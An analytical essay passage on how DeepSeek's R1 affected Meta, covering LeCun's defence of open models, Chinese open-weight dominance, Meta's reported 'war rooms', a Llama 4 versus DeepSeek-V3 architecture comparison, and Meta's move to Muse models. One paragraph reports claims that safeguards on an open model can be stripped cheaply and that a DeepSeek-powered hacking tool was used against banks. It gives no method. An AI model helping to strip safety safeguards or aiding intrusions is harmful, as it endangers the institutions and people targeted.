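Meta, LeCun's employer, stood to gain from his interpretation. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025) observed that Meta had spent two years promoting Llama, but DeepSeek had emerged as "the real open-source disrupter". If DeepSeek's success was a win for openness, Meta could share the credit with a company that had just embarrassed it. Because Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, it could also benefit if AI models became cheap.

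LeCun's later conduct suggests that he believed what he wrote. He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and he still argues for open models though he no longer has Meta's interests to defend. The reasons he has given for leaving are unrelated to openness. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Meta's exclusive focus on large language models contributed to his departure, since LeCun thinks they will never reach human-level intelligence. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he adds that the uses he had in mind, such as controlling industrial processes, didn't suit Meta's business.

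American openness did give a Chinese rival free help, which is a more serious objection, but closed models may have helped Chinese developers too. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American frontier models. If so, keeping the weights secret did not keep the benefits in the United States. Unlike harvesting, publication also brings something in return, because DeepSeek published its improvements.

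The same report shows how much American companies have gained. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families.
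- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified it.

Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. This strongly supports LeCun's point that "everyone can profit", and it comes from politicians who regard the trend as a threat. It is weaker evidence about R1 itself. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, in contrast to the open models of 2026. Others benefited mostly from R1's method.

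The chairs fear that companies will depend on models that later become expensive or unavailable. They note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, which limits the danger, but it would fall behind if it lost access to newer versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months, though it could switch away from most others almost immediately.

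Open models are also available to people LeCun would not want to help. The House report describes attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 in which, according to public reports, the intruder used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. According to the House report, anyone can also strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model for a few thousand dollars. Amodei warned the US Senate in 2023 that a developer who releases a model openly can no longer monitor its use or withdraw access. LeCun reposted a video of that testimony on 22 November 2026 and, as Guancha reports, accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers for years to get open models outlawed. This attacks Amodei's motives without answering his point, which is true of any downloadable model. On the separate question of whether the harm outweighs the benefits, LeCun thinks critics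 greatly overstate the danger.

### Open and Chinese

DeepSeek's success could be a win for both open research and China, though LeCun's post presented the two as alternatives. By late 2026 they had become hard to separate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka ranks as the leading open model, is Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months further behind the frontier. Of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten, seven came from China.

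How much this matters depends partly on why Chinese companies publish their weights. Shao and Graylin, who also think the true race is between open and closed models, say there was no grand strategy and that companies short of chips released their weights so that outside researchers would improve the models and foreign cloud providers would run them. The House chairs call the practice a deliberate state strategy and cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Both could be right about different periods if private companies started the practice and the government adopted it once it worked. But if the chairs are right about the present, a success for open models is also a success for Chinese policy, and LeCun's contrast between open research and China no longer holds.

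LeCun himself soon began to pay attention to where open models came from. In a talk he gave after leaving Meta, covered in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Bets on Paris, Not Palo Alto, for AI's Next Revolution*, he said that American companies were closing up their research while China produced the best freely available language models, and that people need models "not preconditioned to conform to the political views of the Chinese government". According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a secondhand summary of an interview at Davos in January 2026, he again said that the best open models now come from China, and called the trend towards secrecy in Western laboratories "disastrous" for progress. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that by July he was saying the West had no credible open platform left, now that Meta had stepped back from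 Llama.

These remarks are consistent with his belief that openness speeds up research. They fit less well with the idea that nationality was the wrong thing to look at, since he now wants open models that neither China nor a few American companies control. He proposes Project Tapestry, in which many countries would train one shared model. Each would keep its data at home and send only the learned parameters to the others. LeCun presented the plan at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026, in a speech transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He said that he had tried and failed to interest Meta's leadership in such a scheme, and that a worldwide open effort "could actually surpass" the proprietary systems. In January 2025 he had written that open models were already surpassing them.

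## What did Meta do to learn from DeepSeek's methods?

While LeCun said publicly that DeepSeek's success was good news for open research, his colleagues at Meta were reportedly trying to work out how DeepSeek had overtaken them. Meta had built its reputation in AI on its open Llama models, and a much smaller company had just released a better open model.

### The war rooms

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 26 January 2025 that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) summarised the report for Fortune the next day in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*. Two teams were trying to find out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, so that Meta could do the same with Llama. A third was investigating what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth was considering how to restructure Llama to resemble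 DeepSeek's models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform even the next version of Llama.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. The Information cited two employees with direct knowledge of Meta's efforts to catch up, but only one for how the four teams divided the work. Later articles such as The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup Deepseek rattles US tech sector* repeat The Information's report, so they don't confirm it.

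Meta neither confirmed nor denied the war rooms. A spokesperson told The Information that "we regularly evaluate all competitive models in our development process" and that Meta had done so since it formed its generative AI group. This is probably true, so Meta would probably have examined R1 anyway, though routine evaluation doesn't usually take four dedicated teams.

Meta may also have considered using DeepSeek's models directly. On 30 January, The Information (2025) wrote that Meta was evaluating whether to use DeepSeek's AI in its advertising products, despite having spent two years on Llama.

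### Zuckerberg on the record

Three days after the war-room story, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed that Meta was trying to learn from DeepSeek. On Meta's quarterly results call, a JPMorgan analyst asked him what it meant for Meta if DeepSeek and others could build on Llama to train faster and more cheaply. Zuckerberg replied that DeepSeek did "a number of novel things" that Meta was "still digesting", and that it had "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems" (*Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

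So it is on record that Meta was studying DeepSeek's work, thought some of it was new and meant to use it. Only the unnamed employees reported Oldham's worry and the war rooms. Zuckerberg didn't say which advances he had in mind.

Eleven days later, Hassabis said he saw no new scientific advance in DeepSeek's model. This is compatible with Zuckerberg's statement, because a method can be novel without being a scientific advance. The two men disagree only over Hassabis's phrase "known techniques", and Zuckerberg was closer to the truth on that point.

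Zuckerberg had little to lose by praising DeepSeek, though, because if Meta could adopt whatever DeepSeek had invented, those inventions were no great threat to Meta. The sell-off had just shaken investors, and Meta was planning $60–65 billion of capital spending for the year. He told investors that every new company's launch tends to include advances "that the rest of the field learns from". He also said that it was too early to tell what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure spending, but that he would still bet on heavy investment.

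Zuckerberg differed on one point from LeCun, who had told people not to see DeepSeek as a Chinese victory. Earlier in the call, Zuckerberg said that there would be one global open-source standard and that, for national advantage, "it's important that it's an American standard". He said the news about DeepSeek had only strengthened Meta's conviction that open source was the right focus.

### Llama 4 and V3 compared

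Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. They were Meta's first models to use a mixture of experts, in which only some of the sub-networks run for each token. Earlier Llama models were dense, meaning they used every parameter for every token. The table compares Maverick, the larger of the two models Meta released, with DeepSeek's V3, using Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

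| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 17 billion |
| Experts in each mixture layer | 256 routed, 1 shared | 128 routed, 1 shared |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 1 |
| Where the mixture layers are | 58 of 61 layers | Alternating with dense layers |
| Attention | Compressed keys and values (latent attention) | Some layers without position information, interleaved with ordinary ones |

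The smaller model, Scout, has 109 billion parameters and 16 experts, and also uses 17 billion parameters per token. Meta also previewed Behemoth, which was still in training. It has 16 experts and nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active.

Maverick broadly resembles V3. Both send every token to a shared expert as well as to one or more routed experts, although that idea predates DeepSeek. But Meta did not adopt DeepSeek's main change to the mixture of experts, which was to split the experts into many smaller ones and use several at once. Maverick picks one of 128 routed experts for each token, so there are 128 possible choices in a layer. V3 picks 8 of 256, which gives about 400 trillion combinations, though somewhat fewer in practice because DeepSeek limits how many machines a token can be sent to.

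DeepSeek designed its attention method to store less for each earlier token, while Meta designed its own to handle extremely long texts and advertised a limit of 10 million tokens for Scout. Meta's release does not mention latent attention.

Llama 4's later training looks more like DeepSeek's work. Meta found that too much training on example answers can restrict what a model explores during reinforcement learning, so it discarded more than half of those examples for Maverick and 95% for Behemoth. Meta's finding is close to the hypothesis behind R1-Zero, which was trained without any such examples. Meta also filtered out questions with "zero advantage". In GRPO, a question has zero advantage when all the sampled answers get the same score, so Meta may have been using GRPO or something similar. But Meta didn't name the algorithm in its release, and mentioned DeepSeek only as a competitor,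 saying that Maverick could match the latest V3 in reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters.

None of this is good evidence of how original DeepSeek's work was. Engineers study a rival's method because it works better or costs less than their own, whether or not the rival thought of it first. One of the war rooms was reportedly investigating DeepSeek's data, which needn't involve any new idea. Studying a method suggests that Meta lacked something, but another laboratory may already have had it. What Meta adopted is also poor evidence, since Llama 4 has a mixture of experts, which is an old idea, and apparently lacks latent attention, which was new. Zuckerberg's use of the word "novel" is better evidence, because he was at least judging novelty and his engineers had studied the work.

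### Had Meta already chosen a mixture of experts?

CNBC reported in July 2025 that R1 had changed Llama 4's design. Siegler, in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, quotes the account at length. According to CNBC's unnamed sources, R1 caught Meta off guard in January and led it to re-evaluate Llama's underlying architecture. Some staff wanted Llama 4 to stay dense, as Meta had originally planned, but Meta chose a mixture of experts, "due in part to DeepSeek's innovations". (Siegler adds that DeepSeek largely distilled R1 from Llama, which is backwards. DeepSeek trained two Llama-based models on R1's outputs.)

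Zuckerberg's remarks on the January call make this account harder to accept. Nine days after R1's release, he said that "Llama 4 mini" had already finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and that the larger model was looking good. If Llama 4 mini was a mixture of experts, Meta had chosen that design before R1 came out. But Meta never released a model under that name, so Llama 4 mini may have been an early version of Scout or a dense model that Meta abandoned.

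Meta did have time to start again. It reported training Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations per second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. At that speed, pre-training a model of Maverick's size on 30 trillion tokens would take

$$\frac{6\times(17\times10^{9})\times(30\times10^{12})}{32{,}000\times(390\times10^{12})}\approx 245{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

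or a little under three days. The same sum for Behemoth gives about 48 days, and 75 days passed between the release of R1 and that of Llama 4. This is a rough lower limit, since it leaves out design, testing and failed runs, and Maverick also learned from Behemoth during its own training. Still, the calendar doesn't rule out a redesign after R1.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) write in *Meta Superintelligence*, a technical post-mortem for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Meta began training Behemoth with a way of assigning tokens to experts that Google had introduced in 2022, then changed it partway through. V3 does not use Google's method, which suggests that Meta did not originally design Behemoth in imitation of V3.

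Meta may have already been developing mixture-of-experts models alongside dense ones, and DeepSeek's success may have settled an internal argument. That would fit Zuckerberg's remarks and CNBC's phrase "due in part", but no public evidence confirms it. Even if Meta chose mixture of experts before R1 came out, that wouldn't show it acted independently of DeepSeek, which had published its own version of the method in January 2024, a year before R1.

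### Why Llama 4 disappointed

Llama 4 was late and poorly received, and Meta never released Behemoth. Shortly before the launch, Huang reported in *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups* that Meta had delayed it at least twice. CNBC's sources said that the models were not significantly better than open models from China, and that some developers had just wanted a better Llama 3.

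In his title, Siegler blames the mixture of experts, and for some developers the complaint was fair. The design saves computation but not memory, because the whole model has to be loaded though most of it is idle at any moment. Scout does as much computation as a 17-billion-parameter model, but its 109 billion parameters take up about 55 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. CNBC's sources also said dense models are generally simpler to fine-tune and build into apps.

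This explains why Llama 4 was inconvenient but not why it wasn't better, since V3 had done well with the same general design. Patel and colleagues blame four other things for Behemoth's failure, two of which are technical choices that DeepSeek had not made.

To save memory, Meta used chunked attention, which divides the text into fixed blocks. In most layers, a token could draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. A few layers could draw on the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think this was not enough for a model to follow its own reasoning once that reasoning ran past the end of a block. They add that Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem. With DeepSeek V3's latent attention, a token can still draw on all earlier tokens.

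The second was the Google method of assigning tokens, called expert choice. Normally each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, and popular experts can become overloaded. In expert choice each expert instead takes the $N$ tokens that score highest for it, with

$$N=\frac{K\,T}{E}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens being processed together, $E$ the number of experts and $K$ the average number of experts per token. Every expert then gets the same amount of work. But suppose that there are 16 experts and $K$ is 1. In a training batch of about 131,000 tokens, each expert picks its best 8,192. When the finished model is writing answers for 16 users at once, it handles only 16 new tokens at a time, and each expert picks one. The experts are then choosing under conditions quite unlike those in training. Patel and colleagues say that Meta switched to the normal method during the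 run, and that the result was meaningfully worse than if it had used that method from the start. DeepSeek had its own method of balancing the work, so it never needed expert choice.

The other two causes had little to do with architecture. Meta switched from public web data to its own web crawler midway through training and struggled to clean the new data. Its researchers also pursued competing ideas without a leader to decide between them, and added some features to the model without testing them properly. All this is an outside firm's reconstruction, which Meta has not confirmed.

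Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race* gives another reason: Meta had less experience than its rivals with reinforcement learning, the technique behind R1. Llama 4 came out without a reasoning model to compete with R1.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave a vaguer account in January 2026, when he told the journalist Alex Heath that the Llama 4 models had been disappointing, lacked a "point of view" and did nothing outstandingly well, according to Finviz's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth calls Llama 4 a disappointment*. His comments describe the failure more than they explain it, though they are consistent with a project that lacked clear direction. Bosworth was also promoting a new model from a reorganised team, so he had little reason to defend the old ones.

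The claim that copying DeepSeek ruined Llama 4 therefore has little support. If Patel and colleagues are right, Meta might have done better to copy more of V3. A weaker claim, that a late change of plan after R1 left Meta too little time for testing, could be true.

### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg responded to Llama 4's reception by rebuilding Meta's AI organisation. He replaced senior executives, recruited researchers from OpenAI and invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. The Decoder's *Zuckerberg considered external AI systems*, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta also considered sidelining Llama in favour of models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. By July 2025, according to CNBC's sources, Meta's executives and new recruits were questioning whether to keep publishing model weights.

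In December CNBC, again citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek was one of the reasons and that some people at Meta resented R1's use of parts of Llama's architecture. DIGITIMES's summary of the report describes growing concern about how exposed Llama's design was and dissatisfaction with the risks of open source.

The complaint is weak on technical grounds, because R1 kept only part of Llama's design, much of which Meta had borrowed. Zuckerberg had also said openly that Meta hoped to use DeepSeek's advances. The complaint makes more sense commercially, because Meta was paying for research that helped a competitor. Siegler writes that Zuckerberg had asked other companies to share the cost of developing Llama, but none agreed.

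Money may have influenced Meta's plans more than DeepSeek did. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported on 10 December 2025 that Meta might launch its next model, codenamed Avocado, as a closed model and sell access to it, as Google and OpenAI do. eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* calls this a potential U-turn.

Meta released Muse Spark, the reorganised team's first model, in 2026 without open weights. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta said the model matched Maverick with less than a tenth of the training computation, but it did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training methods. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Meta had finally adopted latent attention or anything else from DeepSeek. Withholding the architecture also addressed the staff's complaint more directly than withholding the weights did,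 because a rival can copy a published design without the weights.

Meta then partly reversed course. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would open the weights. On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them per token. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model can run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. It uses about 5% of its parameters per token, nearly the same share as V3, but this similarity doesn't show that Meta took the design from DeepSeek.

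Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, notes that Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, whereas DeepSeek's MIT licence lets everyone do so. By then Meta also had a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep it proprietary.
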